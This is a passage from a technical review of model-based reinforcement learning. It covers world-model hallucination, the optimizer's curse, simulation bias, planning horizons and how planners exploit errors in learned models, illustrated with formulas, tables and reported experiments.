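GRPO weakens the penalty by rescaling the rewards afterwards. If a group of eight rollouts contains one genuine success with *H* = 0 and one false success with *H* = 0.5, the penalty changes their advantages from +1.62 each to +1.79 for the genuine success and +1.44 for the false one, so training still strongly reinforces the false success. If the false success is the only success in the group, the penalty shrinks its reward and the group's standard deviation by the same factor, so its advantage stays at +2.47. By this formula, the method can help the policy prefer reliable successes to doubtful ones, but it can't stop the policy from learning false successes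 when it has no genuine ones.

In LIBERO, each policy again started from one demonstration per task and trained for 200 steps:

| Success rate in LIBERO (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 61.5 | 36.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 48.0 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| WoVR without model updates | 69.2 | 49.6 | 64.0 | 60.9 |
| HaWMPO | 77.2 | 52.2 | 61.6 | 63.7 |

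The WoVR baseline in the table lacks the updates that contributed most in WoVR's own ablation, and it scores well below the results Jiang and colleagues published. Its scores are also identical to HaWMPO's without the penalty. The table therefore measures what the penalty adds to a fixed model but doesn't show that HaWMPO beats the complete WoVR method.

The penalty helped clearly on Spatial and slightly on Object, but it hurt on Goal. A stronger penalty, α = 1, raised Goal to 66.2 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to more severe hallucination in that suite. If so, anyone using the method has to tune α for each set of tasks, which requires testing in the real environment.

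The estimates were good on a small test. People examined 50 groups of generated frames and marked 18 as hallucinated. The network gave a hallucinated group a higher score than a faithful one 94 percent of the time. Image quality alone was misleading, because the hallucinated groups tended to look better. The test doesn't show whether the estimates stay accurate once a policy has trained against them. Training can exploit the network's errors too, because the policy gets more reward by finding false successes that the network scores low.

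On a G1 humanoid robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the starting policy. The two tasks were putting a tissue in a box and putting headphones on a stand. Differences of three to five trials could easily be luck, and the team describes the evidence as preliminary.

### Which stage fails, and can anyone predict it?

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, traced failures to particular stages of a model. In June 2026 they published recordings of 210 simulated tasks, from robot arms to arcade games, and trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of them. They found three kinds of failure:

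- The image encoder can misrepresent the scene before any prediction takes place. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it placed the player and the goal correctly but drew the walls of a maze from its training data.
- The part that predicts the next state can ignore the action. The video looks plausible, but a different action would have produced nearly the same one.
- A longer rollout can drift into impossible events, such as a ball in the game Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

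The Doom model had at least one of these faults, because its encoder often got the number of monsters wrong. Putting out a fireball looks most like the impossible events that occur when a rollout drifts.

In unfamiliar environments, the encoder limited the model's accuracy. For each of the ten tasks left out of training, Hansen and Wang collected 50 new recordings from a random policy. When they trained only the predictive part on these, its rollouts were much less accurate than repeating the last real frame. When they also trained the encoder and decoder, the rollouts became more accurate than the repeated frame. A policy trained on a bad encoding would be learning in the wrong environment, even if the predictions were good.

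They also tested three warning signs that don't require knowing the true outcome. These were how much a predicted state changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again, how unsettled the prediction remains in the last steps of its computation, and how much predictions vary when the model repeats them with different random noise. Each had a correlation of about 0.80 with the actual error of short rollouts, after correcting for the amount of movement in the scene.

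The three warning signs also helped identify the tasks on which the model failed. When one failing task was compared with one sound task, the signs ranked the pair correctly 87 to 89 percent of the time if the model ignored actions, and 92 to 94 percent if the scene diverged. The amount of movement alone achieved 80 and 93 percent, respectively. The signs were therefore more useful for detecting ignored actions than diverging scenes, where they added almost nothing to the observation that busy scenes are hard to predict.

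These tests used recorded behaviour, so they show where a model is inaccurate but not how a policy would exploit its errors. A warning sign that works on recordings may fail on rollouts from a policy that training has pushed towards situations the model predicts poorly. The model is also small by current standards, and all the tasks are simulated.

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. The evidence supports this if coverage means variety. The number of recorded frames for a task barely predicted failure, but sampling training examples evenly across tasks, instead of favouring tasks with long recordings, improved accuracy without new data.

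They then used error-seeking to collect training data. A planner searched for action sequences with the highest predicted hallucination and ran them in the task's own simulator, which recorded the actual outcomes. Retraining the model on 50 such recordings for each new task raised the average planning score from 0.276 to 0.325, where 1 is the best possible. Retraining on recordings of expert or human play raised it to 0.362, while retraining on random play, the only source of data for the Doom model, lowered it to 0.228. These differences are rough because each task had only three test runs.

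## Why choosing the best of many candidates selects errors

A model's errors can mislead a search even when they are random and average out to zero, because the search keeps the plan with the highest score, and a high score can come from a good plan or from an error in the plan's favor. How far the chosen plan's score overstates its true return depends partly on the optimization budget, which *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) defines for planners as the number of candidate action sequences scored in one search. A run of the cross-entropy method (CEM) that scores 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds has a budget of 9,000, regardless of sequence length.

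### The optimizer's curse

Suppose *K* plans all have the same true return, and the model scores each one with a Gaussian error of mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The model underrates a randomly chosen plan as often as it overrates it. But the plan with the highest score is the one with the largest error, and the average size of that error is at most

*s*√(2 ln *K*).

To see why, let *m* be the largest of the *K* errors. For any positive number *t*, exp(*tm*) is at most the sum of exp(*tε*) over all the errors *ε*, and each term of that sum averages exp(*t*²*s*²/2). Taking logarithms shows that *m* averages at most (ln *K*)/*t* + *ts*²/2. This expression is smallest when *t* = √(2 ln *K*)/*s*, where it equals the bound, *s*√(2 ln *K*).

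| Candidates *K* | Upper bound on the winner's overestimate | Average if the errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1*s* | 1.5*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.7*s* | 3.2*s* |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3*s* | 4.9*s* |

The bound also holds when similar plans have similar errors, although the overestimate is then smaller. Increasing the number of candidates from a thousand to a million raises the bound by only 41 percent, whereas halving *s* halves it.

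Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*, a term from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. In their simplest example, quoted in the online explainer *Optimizer's curse*, someone estimates the values of three options, each with a standard error of 1, and picks the one with the highest estimate. All three options are worth zero, but the chosen option's estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

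When the options differ in true value, the disappointment shrinks, because the best option often wins on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these figures for three options with evenly spaced true values:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
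| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of a mistake in the simulation, the 2006 paper understated the disappointment at a gap of 1, reporting it as only 0.22. The curse therefore shrinks more slowly as the gap grows than the paper first reported.

### Why the curse alone doesn't make plans worse

An overestimated plan can still be a good one. Suppose the true returns of the candidates also follow a Gaussian distribution, with standard deviation *τ*. A winner that scores *A* points above the average candidate is then, on average, really better by

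*A* × *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²),

and the rest of its lead is error. If *τ* and *s* are equal, half the lead is real. The best of 10 candidates scores about 2.2*s* above average and is really 1.1*s* better. The best of 1,000 scores 4.6*s* above average and is really 2.3*s* better. The larger budget produces a more exaggerated prediction, but also a better plan.

For the true return to fall as the budget grows, something else has to go wrong. One possibility is that the errors have heavy tails, meaning that a few plans have errors far larger than a Gaussian distribution would allow. Imagine a model that scores nearly every plan correctly, but one plan in 10,000 triggers an error that puts it ahead of all the others. In reality, such a plan is only average. If the true returns of the other plans are Gaussian, the results are as follows, in standard deviations above the average plan:

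| Candidates | Chance that at least one triggers the error | Mean true return of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

More search helps until the sample is likely to contain one of the bad plans, and then it destroys the whole gain.

### A bug that needs ten actions in a row

A simulator bug that only a particular sequence triggers is an extreme case of selecting errors. The simulator may be exact for every other sequence, so its average error matters much less than whether the search ever tries the one that triggers the bug.

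Suppose the bug needs ten particular actions in a row, with four choices at each step. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so one random try succeeds with a probability of about one in a million. The chance that a million tries include at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/4¹⁰)^1,000,000 ≈ 61%.

Each additional required action quadruples the number of tries needed. With the same million tries, the chance drops to 21 percent for eleven actions and 6 percent for twelve.

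Unlike the optimizer's curse, such a bug usually has no visible effect in a small number of rollouts. An engineer who tests the simulator with 10,000 random rollouts has only a 1 percent chance of triggering the ten-action bug, and will probably see perfect agreement between predicted and true returns. A later search with a few million rollouts will almost certainly trigger it.

These numbers apply to a search that guesses blindly. If the score rises with every correct action, the search can build on each improvement. A search that starts with all ten actions wrong, changes one at random on each try, and keeps the change if the score goes up reaches the complete sequence after about 88 tries on average. If the score rises only when the first five actions are right and again when all ten are, a search that guesses the first half and then the second needs about 2,000 tries.

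Partial success doesn't help the search if an exploit's first steps lower the score. The delivery cart, for example, has to spend charge before it can gain any. The number of tries needed to find an exploit therefore depends as much on how incomplete versions of it score as on how many actions it takes.

### Selecting again from what was already selected

CEM and gradient-based planners start each round from the results of the last, so the errors of later candidates no longer average zero. As the search closes in on a good region, the remaining candidates become about equally good, so *τ* shrinks. If *s* doesn't shrink with it, the formula for Gaussian returns suggests that selection will depend increasingly on errors.

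Tian and colleagues measured this on the Wall task by running 50 of CEM's candidates from a given round in the simulator and comparing their real costs with the predicted ones. In round 10, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs. In round 20, only 44 percent did, so the planner was selecting mostly on model error. Success on this task peaked at round 11.

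They also compared two ways of spending a larger budget:

| Sequences per round × rounds | Total sequences | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 30 | 9,000 | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| 900 × 30 | 27,000 | 45% | 59% | 76% |
| 300 × 60 | 18,000 | 28% | 64% | 75% |

Neither doubling the rounds nor tripling the sequences in each round significantly improved results on any task. On Wall, doubling the rounds did more harm, although it added fewer sequences in total. The number of candidates therefore doesn't fully measure how strongly a search exploits a model's errors. The number of times the search selects from its own earlier selections seems to matter more, at least on this task.

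Liu and colleagues found a similar difference with their simulated maze robot. On average, the model underestimated the robot's distance from the target by 1.9 units for action sequences taken from recordings, and by 17.4 units for sequences selected by a gradient search with 100 starting points and up to 90 steps. The team also trained a network to propose sequences that suited the goal. Choosing the best of 100 proposals, with no further optimization, left the robot 20.2 units from its target, closer than gradient search did at any number of steps they tested.

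Selection isn't the only cause of gaps between prediction and outcome. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* reports that every planner's predictions were too optimistic by roughly two points. The simpler explanation is that part of each prediction comes from a network that estimates later rewards, and its training deliberately favours better-than-average outcomes.

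*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) isolated the effect of the number of optimization steps in a single decision. The task was to push a block into a given position, with eight scenes and two learned models. In each of the 16 combinations, the planner first carried out the same ten commands. It then made one decision with 4, 8 or 12 optimization steps, and every later decision with 8. It succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 combinations, respectively. In both cases where more steps turned a success into a failure, the failed plan had the lower predicted cost. With one model, for example, the four-step plan had a predicted cost of 19.7 and succeeded, while the eight-step plan had a predicted cost of 10.3 and failed. The comparison is unusually clean because nothing else differed between the runs, but both of these failures occurred in the same scene, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

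### Training curves that diverge

During policy training, the amount of optimization depends partly on the number of updates. In an early example published in 2018, Kurutach and colleagues trained a policy for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, inside a single learned model. As the updates continued, the policy's return in the model kept rising while its return in the real task fell.

A common precaution is to stop training when the policy no longer improves from starting positions it hasn't trained on. This tests whether the policy works from elsewhere, but Kurutach and colleagues found it insufficient because the same model, with the same errors, still computes the return.

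A more recent example comes from a battle-arena game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained one team's policy entirely inside a learned model, in imagined games of 1,400 steps. After every update, the policy played 60 real test games from each side of the map against a strong fixed opponent. It never won from one side, so all win counts below are for the other. Kieto used the test games to measure progress and help choose between policies, and collected new data for the model from separate real games. The policy received no rewards from either kind of real game.

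In two runs, the policy repeatedly reached a win rate of about half in its 60 test games, then dropped to eight wins or fewer after another four to six updates. The two runs needed nine resets in total. Inside the model, training seemed to progress steadily. During the collapse in one run, real wins had a correlation of only 0.23 with the imagined reward, but 0.84 with kills and 0.82 with deaths in the real games, because the policy was learning to stop fighting.

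Model exploitation only partly explains the collapse. The model overpredicted the experience gained from safe play, but the reward formula also penalized deaths, which made avoiding fights attractive. Removing that penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates. Also adding a penalty for moving too far from the best policy so far prevented it. With both changes, and with the model still learning from new real games, the policy's win rate in real games rose from 53 to 70 percent. More training helped once the model's data reflected the current policy and the policy couldn't move far beyond that data.

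Kieto's results also show the optimizer's curse with no model involved. The policy that looked best before these runs had won 45 percent of its 60 test games, but it won 34 percent of 300 games with new random seeds. By chance alone, the win rate over 60 games has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so one would expect a drop of about 11 points after choosing the best of 20 equally good policies. For the final choice, Kieto played 300 games per candidate, and the drop was only 4 points.

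*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports a reproduction of VLAW, a method that alternates between updating a video model and improving a robot policy. Over successive rounds of training, success on one simulated task fell from 59 percent to 46 percent and then to 14 percent. This decline doesn't by itself show that the policy was exploiting the video model, because videos that don't follow the robot's actions would also make bad training examples, even if nothing selected for errors.

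### Simulation optimization bias

The same bias affects hand-written simulators when engineers are unsure of the settings, such as a robot's weight or the friction in its joints. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it the *simulation optimization bias*. They train a policy on *n* variants of a simulator with randomly drawn settings. Let *J*(*θ*, *ξ*) be the return of a policy with parameters *θ* in a variant with settings *ξ*, and let *Ĵₙ*(*θ*) be its average return over the *n* variants. The bias is

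*b* = E[max *Ĵₙ*(*θ*)] − max E[*J*(*θ*, *ξ*)],

where E is the average over random settings and each maximum is over all policies. The first term is what the best policy appears to earn during training. The second is the most that any one policy can earn on average over all possible settings. The bias is never negative, because the first term lets the policy suit itself to whichever variants happened to come up.

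Suppose a floor is either slippery or rough, with equal probability. One policy scores 10 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, a second does the reverse, and a cautious third scores 6 on both. The cautious policy has the best average, 6. But a search that uses only one variant always picks a specialist that scores 10 on it, so the bias is 4. With two variants, half of the draws contain both kinds of floor, and the cautious policy wins in those draws, which reduces the bias to 2. The bias is 1.5 with three variants and about 0.5 with ten.

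Muratore and colleagues prove that an extra variant never increases the bias. The average return over *n* + 1 variants equals the average of *n* + 1 smaller averages, each of which leaves out one variant. Choosing the best policy separately for each smaller average gives at least as high a return as choosing one policy for all of them. In their example, someone who doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus has to set a catapult to throw them as low as possible. With 30 random draws, the bias is still 0.91 metres.

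The chosen policy's real return falls short of its estimated return by at least the bias, because the policy can't do better than the best possible one. On a real device that balances a ball on a plate, policies trained on a single simulator failed in all but two trials, while those trained on many variants of the simulator mostly worked.

Adding variants reduces only the part of the error that differs between them. If every variant contains the same fault in its collision code, a policy can exploit that fault in all of them, and the formula will give a bias close to zero. The chosen range of settings may also be wrong. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses a policy's results on the real system to adjust the range.

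### When a larger budget helps

A search that considers more policies can find better ones as well as more overrated ones. Arumugam and colleagues express this as a theorem. If a planner picks the policy with the highest model return from a limited set, its loss compared with the best policy of all is at most

(loss of the best policy in the set) + 2 × (largest error in the return of any policy in the set).

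Adding policies to the set can only reduce the first term and increase the second. Their limit on the second term grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies, much like the optimizer's curse. It shrinks with the square root of *n*, the number of observations of each action in each state used to build the model. Doubling the data therefore offsets squaring the number of policies.

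They tested the trade-off on Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently. Policies with larger neural networks can represent more behaviours, so the team varied the network from 1 to 2,000 hidden units and trained each policy in the same learned model. The model return kept rising with network size, but the true return rose only up to about 250 units and then fell.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers all policies whose choices may change from one time step to the next. It proves that a model that ranks these policies differently from reality must put at least one pair in reverse order, unless the policies are all equal in the model or in reality. The proof doesn't rule out safe search, because it doesn't establish how much return such a reversal loses or how much search it takes to reach one. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted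 and actual returns when a planner swung up a simulated two-part pendulum, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step are the likely reasons.

A larger budget can also have almost no effect. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of starting points for their gradient-based planner from 100 to 500 at the lowest level, its average success rate went from 72 to 70 percent.

Whether more search helps also depends on whether the good solution or the bug is easier to find. Suppose the good solution requires eight particular actions, each chosen from four options, and the bug requires ten. After 200,000 random tries, the search has a 95 percent chance of having found the good solution and a 17 percent chance of having found the bug. After five million tries, it has almost certainly found both, and it will choose the bug if the bug scores higher. If the bug instead requires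 eight actions and the good solution ten, the search will probably find the bug first. More tries won't correct the choice if the bug scores higher, because the search will keep the bug even after it finds the good solution.

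## How a longer planning horizon widens the set of exploits

Each extra step multiplies the number of plans a search can choose from and adds a prediction that may be wrong. Both make it easier to find a plan whose value the model overestimates. The overestimate's growth rate depends on whether the errors along a plan cancel out, add up or distort later predictions.

### Small errors along a deep tree

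Suppose a planner chooses one of *A* actions at each of *H* steps, so the possible plans form a tree with *A*^*H* paths. Suppose also that every plan has the same true return, and that the model predicts the reward on each branch with an independent Gaussian error of mean zero and standard deviation *s*.

If the planner picks a path without looking at the predictions, positive and negative errors partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of *s*√*H*. If it picks the path with the highest predicted return, they no longer cancel. The bound from the previous section, √(2 ln *K*) standard deviations for the best of *K* candidates, then gives an average overestimate of at most

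*s*√*H* × √(2 ln *A*^*H*) = *sH*√(2 ln *A*).

With four actions per step, the results are:

| Steps | Number of plans | Typical error of a fixed plan | Bound on the best plan's overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 2.2*s* | 8.3*s* |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 4.5*s* | 33.3*s* |

Quadrupling the number of steps doubles the typical error of a fixed plan but quadruples the bound on the best plan's average error. In deep trees, the actual average is close to that bound. *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017), a mathematical text on random surfaces, includes a theorem that gives this average as *sH*√(2 ln *A*) minus a correction that grows only with the logarithm of *H*.

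None of the errors in the best plan has to be unusual. An overestimate of 33.3*s* over 20 steps averages 1.7*s* per step, and about one branch in 20 has an error at least that large. A check for extreme predictions would probably pass every step, because the only unusual thing about the plan is that nearly all its errors are favourable. The plan resembles a multi-step exploit, but leaving out one step would reduce the false gain without removing it.

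A planner can exploit model errors without scoring a trillion plans. If it builds its plan one step at a time and always takes the branch with the highest predicted reward, it picks up the largest of four errors at each step, which averages 1.03*s*. After 20 steps, it has scored only 80 branches and its overestimate is about 20.6*s*. A planner that draws 9,000 complete plans at random has a smaller overestimate, averaging at most 19.1*s*, and with a fixed number of draws this limit grows only with √*H*.

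As before, the overestimate is smaller if similar plans have similar errors, as they usually do with a neural network. If the true rewards also vary independently from branch to branch, the same fraction of the winning plan's predicted lead is real at every depth. A longer horizon then has the same effect as a larger budget, making the prediction more exaggerated but also the plan better. Deeper planning makes the outcome worse only if the predictions themselves get worse with depth.

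### The simulation lemma

Errors in a learned model often compound over many steps, because the model computes each state from its own previous prediction, so an early mistake makes later predictions start from the wrong state. The standard result about such errors is the simulation lemma. If a model's one-step predictions are nearly right in every state, then every policy earns nearly the same reward in the model as in reality, but the possible gap grows with roughly the square of the effective horizon.

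To put this in symbols, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let *h* = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon. Let η be the model's largest error in predicting a reward. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. The original lemma, as given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, is then equivalent to

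|model return − true return| ≤ η*h* + δ*h*(*h* − 1).

The square appears because, at each of about *h* steps, a share δ of the probability can go to the wrong outcomes, and each such error can lose all the later rewards, which are worth up to about *h*.

For long horizons the formula is too pessimistic. It adds a fresh δ at every step, even after the total has passed 100 percent. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree, which is at least (1 − δ)^*t* after *t* steps. If the rewards are exact, this limits the gap to

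δ*h*(*h* − 1) / (1 + δ(*h* − 1)).

With a one-step error of 1 percent (δ = 0.01), the two versions compare as follows:

| Effective horizon | Highest possible return | Original bound | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The improved bound is the tightest possible without extra assumptions, because a simple case reaches it. In this case, a machine earns 1 point per step for as long as it runs. The model predicts that it will run forever, but it has a 1 percent chance of breaking down permanently at each step. Each one-step prediction has a 99 percent chance of being right, yet with an effective horizon of 100 steps, the model return is 100 and the true return is only 50.3.

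Both bounds apply to one policy at a time. A search that picks the best policy in the model can lose up to twice as much, because the model's estimates may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the one that is actually best.

### More policies that a wrong model could make look best

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a model's estimate of a policy's value. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied how many different policies could look best under an inaccurate model. They distinguish the task's discount factor, which is used to evaluate the resulting policy, from the planner's, which can be lower.

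When the states, actions and rewards are fixed but the transition model, which gives the probabilities of the next states, can vary freely, different models can make different policies optimal. The set of policies that are optimal under at least one model depends on the planner's discount factor. At a discount factor of 0, the set contains only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state, assuming there are no ties. Raising the discount factor can add policies to the set but never removes any. With *S* states and *A* actions, the set eventually contains at least *A*^(*S* − 2) of the *A*^*S* possible policies, provided that the best reward is not equally high in every state. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024.

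Lengthening the horizon doesn't remove any policies from the set that are optimal under some transition model. If a policy is optimal under one model, we can construct a slower model in which the state often stays the same for a step. This delay offsets the longer horizon, so the same policy is optimal at the higher discount factor.

The proof that the set becomes so large uses a different construction, which shows how transition errors create exploits. For almost any policy, however bad, one can construct a model in which each of the policy's actions leads permanently to the state with the highest reward, while every other action leads permanently to a worse one. A good immediate reward can still outweigh this false prediction if the planner is short-sighted, but no immediate reward can if the horizon is long enough.

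Similarly, the delivery cart's battery exploit becomes worthwhile only when the discount factor exceeds about 0.89, which corresponds to an effective horizon of roughly nine steps.

Jiang and colleagues turn this into a limit on how much return the planner loses by using an estimated model. Let *h* be the planner's effective horizon and *h*ₑ the task's. Let *N* be the number of policies in the set, and *n* the number of times the data include each action in each state. If the largest reward is 1 and the rewards are known, then with probability at least 1 − *p*,

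loss ≤ (*h*ₑ − *h*) + 2*h*²√( ln(2*SAN*/*p*) / 2*n* ).

The difference *h*ₑ − *h* is the loss from short-sightedness, and it shrinks to zero as the planner's horizon approaches the task's. The rest of the loss comes from model errors. This part grows with the planner's horizon and the number of policies in the set, and shrinks as data accumulate. An intermediate horizon can therefore give the lowest total loss.

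### What happened in random problems

To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. They estimated each transition model from 2, 5, 10 or 20 observations of each action in each state, computed the best policy for a range of planning discount factors, and evaluated each policy with a discount factor of 0.99. As the planning discount factor increased, lengthening the horizon, the return in the estimated model kept rising, but the true return rose and then fell. With more data, the true return peaked at a longer horizon.

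A further test used more realistic data, 5 to 50 random runs of ten steps each. The best planning discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of two or three steps, although the evaluation used one of 100.

That result probably exaggerates the benefit of short horizons. In these problems each action leads at random to one of five states, so the effect of a decision fades quickly and planning far ahead helps little. With Murphy's Nintendo planner, by contrast, Mario could not clear a pipe until the planner searched much further ahead.

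The formula is much less robust than the measured U shape it predicts, and it also gives little practical guidance about where the bottom of the U lies. With 20 observations of each action, its bound on the loss is nearly 100 at every horizon, and 100 is the most a policy could lose in these problems. Arumugam and colleagues calculated that the formula would make the full horizon the best choice only with more than about 900,000 observations.

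The same pattern appeared when the simulator was accurate. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, an algorithm that builds a search tree from sampled trajectories, on RockSample, a standard test in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. The tree covers only a small part of what could happen, so it is a rough model of the problem. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of trajectories grew from 5,000 to 20,000 and 100,000. The best depth therefore depends on the number of trajectories as well as on the simulator, and a deep search with few samples can perform poorly even if the simulator has no bugs.

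*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) showed that the extra data can come from related tasks. As an agent gathered experience from a series of them, its models of new tasks improved and it could plan further ahead.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, studied how far ahead an agent benefits from planning. Every finite problem has a discount factor above which the best policy stops changing. Planning with a higher discount factor can't improve the decision, but still exposes the planner to model errors. In 10,000 random problems, this threshold tended to fall as the researchers merged states that the agent could no longer tell apart.

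They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. Agents with the longest horizon earned the most reward when the sensors were exact, but those with a shorter horizon could do better when the sensors were slightly noisy. These agents learned by trial and error without a model, so a shorter horizon can help for reasons other than avoiding model exploitation.

### How gradually the set grows

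Jiang and colleagues proved that the set of potentially optimal policies grows with the discount factor, but they didn't show how smoothly. If the set stayed small and then jumped to nearly its full size, lowering the discount factor would give only coarse control over its size. Arumugam and colleagues estimated the growth for the same kind of random problem. They kept the rewards fixed and drew random transition models until 5,000 in a row had produced no new optimal policy.

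The set grew gradually with the discount factor γ. Its size was approximately 11*e*^γ − 10, which gives 1 policy at a discount factor of 0, about 8 at 0.5 and about 20 at 0.99. This is far below the 256 policies that the theorem guarantees for a high enough discount factor, because the theorem counts policies that are optimal only in a specially constructed model and seldom in a random one. A learned model's errors are neither random in this sense nor designed to mislead, so the number of policies it could make look best is probably in between.

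They then kept the planner's full horizon but made it assume instead that it would take a random action with probability ε at every step. Under this assumption, a plan that requires many actions in an exact order loses much of its predicted value. If a bug requires ten particular actions with four choices each, an agent that acts at random 10 percent of the time completes the sequence in 46 percent of attempts, and one that does so 30 percent of the time completes it in only 8 percent.

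This restriction also produced a U-shaped loss curve, with some randomness reducing the loss and too much increasing it. The best amount of randomness fell as the data grew. The curves looked almost like mirror images of those for the discount factor. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that the two methods may work for the same reason, because a chain of partly random actions makes distant states less predictable and reduces their influence on the plan. But the method also lowers the value of good plans that need precise timing, because it can't distinguish them from exploits.

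### Reversed rankings are nearly unavoidable

The growing set covers every conceivable transition model, including absurd ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines what can go wrong when the model is only slightly inaccurate. It counts a model as exploitable if it reverses the ranking of even one pair of policies. Its main theorem extends the earlier result, about policies that may change over time, to ordinary policies, which assign a probability to each action based only on the current state.

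Slightly adjusting the probabilities of one such policy changes its return in the model and in reality. If some adjustment raises one return and lowers the other, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. Avoiding this requires the direction of fastest improvement to be the same in the model and in reality for every policy. The proof shows that the model's ranking of all policies then matches their real ranking exactly. Therefore, except when every policy has the same return, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly.

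The theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small variations of it. It therefore still applies if we consider only policies that are close to the best in reality, or only policies that are almost deterministic. A short list of distinct candidates is safer, because the model ranks the whole list correctly if the candidates' true returns differ by more than the model's errors can shift them.

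As with the earlier result, even if the model reverses a ranking, an optimizer may not find the reversal or lose much by it. The two policies may differ by only a millionth of a point, or both may be mediocre, in which case a search for the policy the model ranks highest will select neither.

### The safe horizon

The paper therefore adds a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if the model prefers one policy by more than ε and reality prefers the other by more than ε. For that to happen, the model must misjudge the return of at least one of the two policies by more than ε. The improved simulation lemma rules this out as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

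*H* = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this the safe horizon. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1, and the model's only errors are in its transitions. If the tolerance is 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon only about ninefold, to 101 steps.

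In a variant of the machine that breaks down, one setting never causes a breakdown and the other carries a 1 percent chance of a permanent breakdown at each step. The model swaps their risks, so a planner always chooses the risky setting. With an effective horizon of 11, the planner earns 10 points instead of 11, which is exactly the tolerated loss. With a horizon of 101, which is beyond the limit, it earns 50.5 instead of 101.

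A fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because one point is a smaller share of a larger total. If the designer instead accepts reversals worth up to 10 percent of the highest possible return, the same reasoning gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which is about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and 1,112 for an error of 0.0001. How much a more accurate model lengthens the safe horizon therefore depends heavily on how the designer expresses the tolerance.

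The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee that no reversal larger than the tolerance exists at shorter horizons. At longer horizons, some models with the same δ contain such a reversal, but a particular model may not.

The guarantee is almost useless for simulators with isolated bugs. The cart's simulator is exact except when the cart puts down a parcel, when it always computes the wrong next state. Since δ measures the worst error anywhere, it equals 1, and with a tolerance of 1 the safe horizon is two steps. The formula is more informative for a model with many small errors in its probabilities. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it doesn't directly cover robots, whose positions and movements vary continuously.

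### Measuring the effect of depth

Theory shows that a longer horizon can create exploits, but experiments are needed to measure how often this limits a planner in practice. *HaM-World* (2026) tested this with a learned model of simulated machines, including a running cheetah and a pole on a cart. Extending the planner's horizon past 6 to 14 steps lowered the return on three of four tasks. The model's predictions also got worse further ahead. It was more accurate than two rival models on all four tasks at three and five steps ahead, but at 20 steps it was not the most accurate on any task.

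This fits the idea that deeper plans depend on worse predictions, but it doesn't prove that the planner exploited the prediction errors. The planner had the same number of candidate sequences at each horizon, even though a 20-step plan contains more than three times as many actions as a six-step plan, so the search may have found worse plans at longer horizons. Running the same search in the true simulator at each horizon would separate the two explanations, since any remaining decline could not come from model errors.

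The navigation test in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* suggests that depth has a weaker effect. When the horizon tripled from 10 to 30 steps, the gap between predicted and actual scores grew by less than a fifth. The tree calculation would give growth of about 70 percent if errors were independent and the number of random samples were fixed.

### A long-range failure with a different cause

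A planner can also fail on distant goals for reasons unrelated to compounding errors. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt the published model LeWorldModel and tested it on TwoRoom, where a dot must move through a door between two rooms. The planner reached 94 percent of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26 percent of goals that were 100 steps away.

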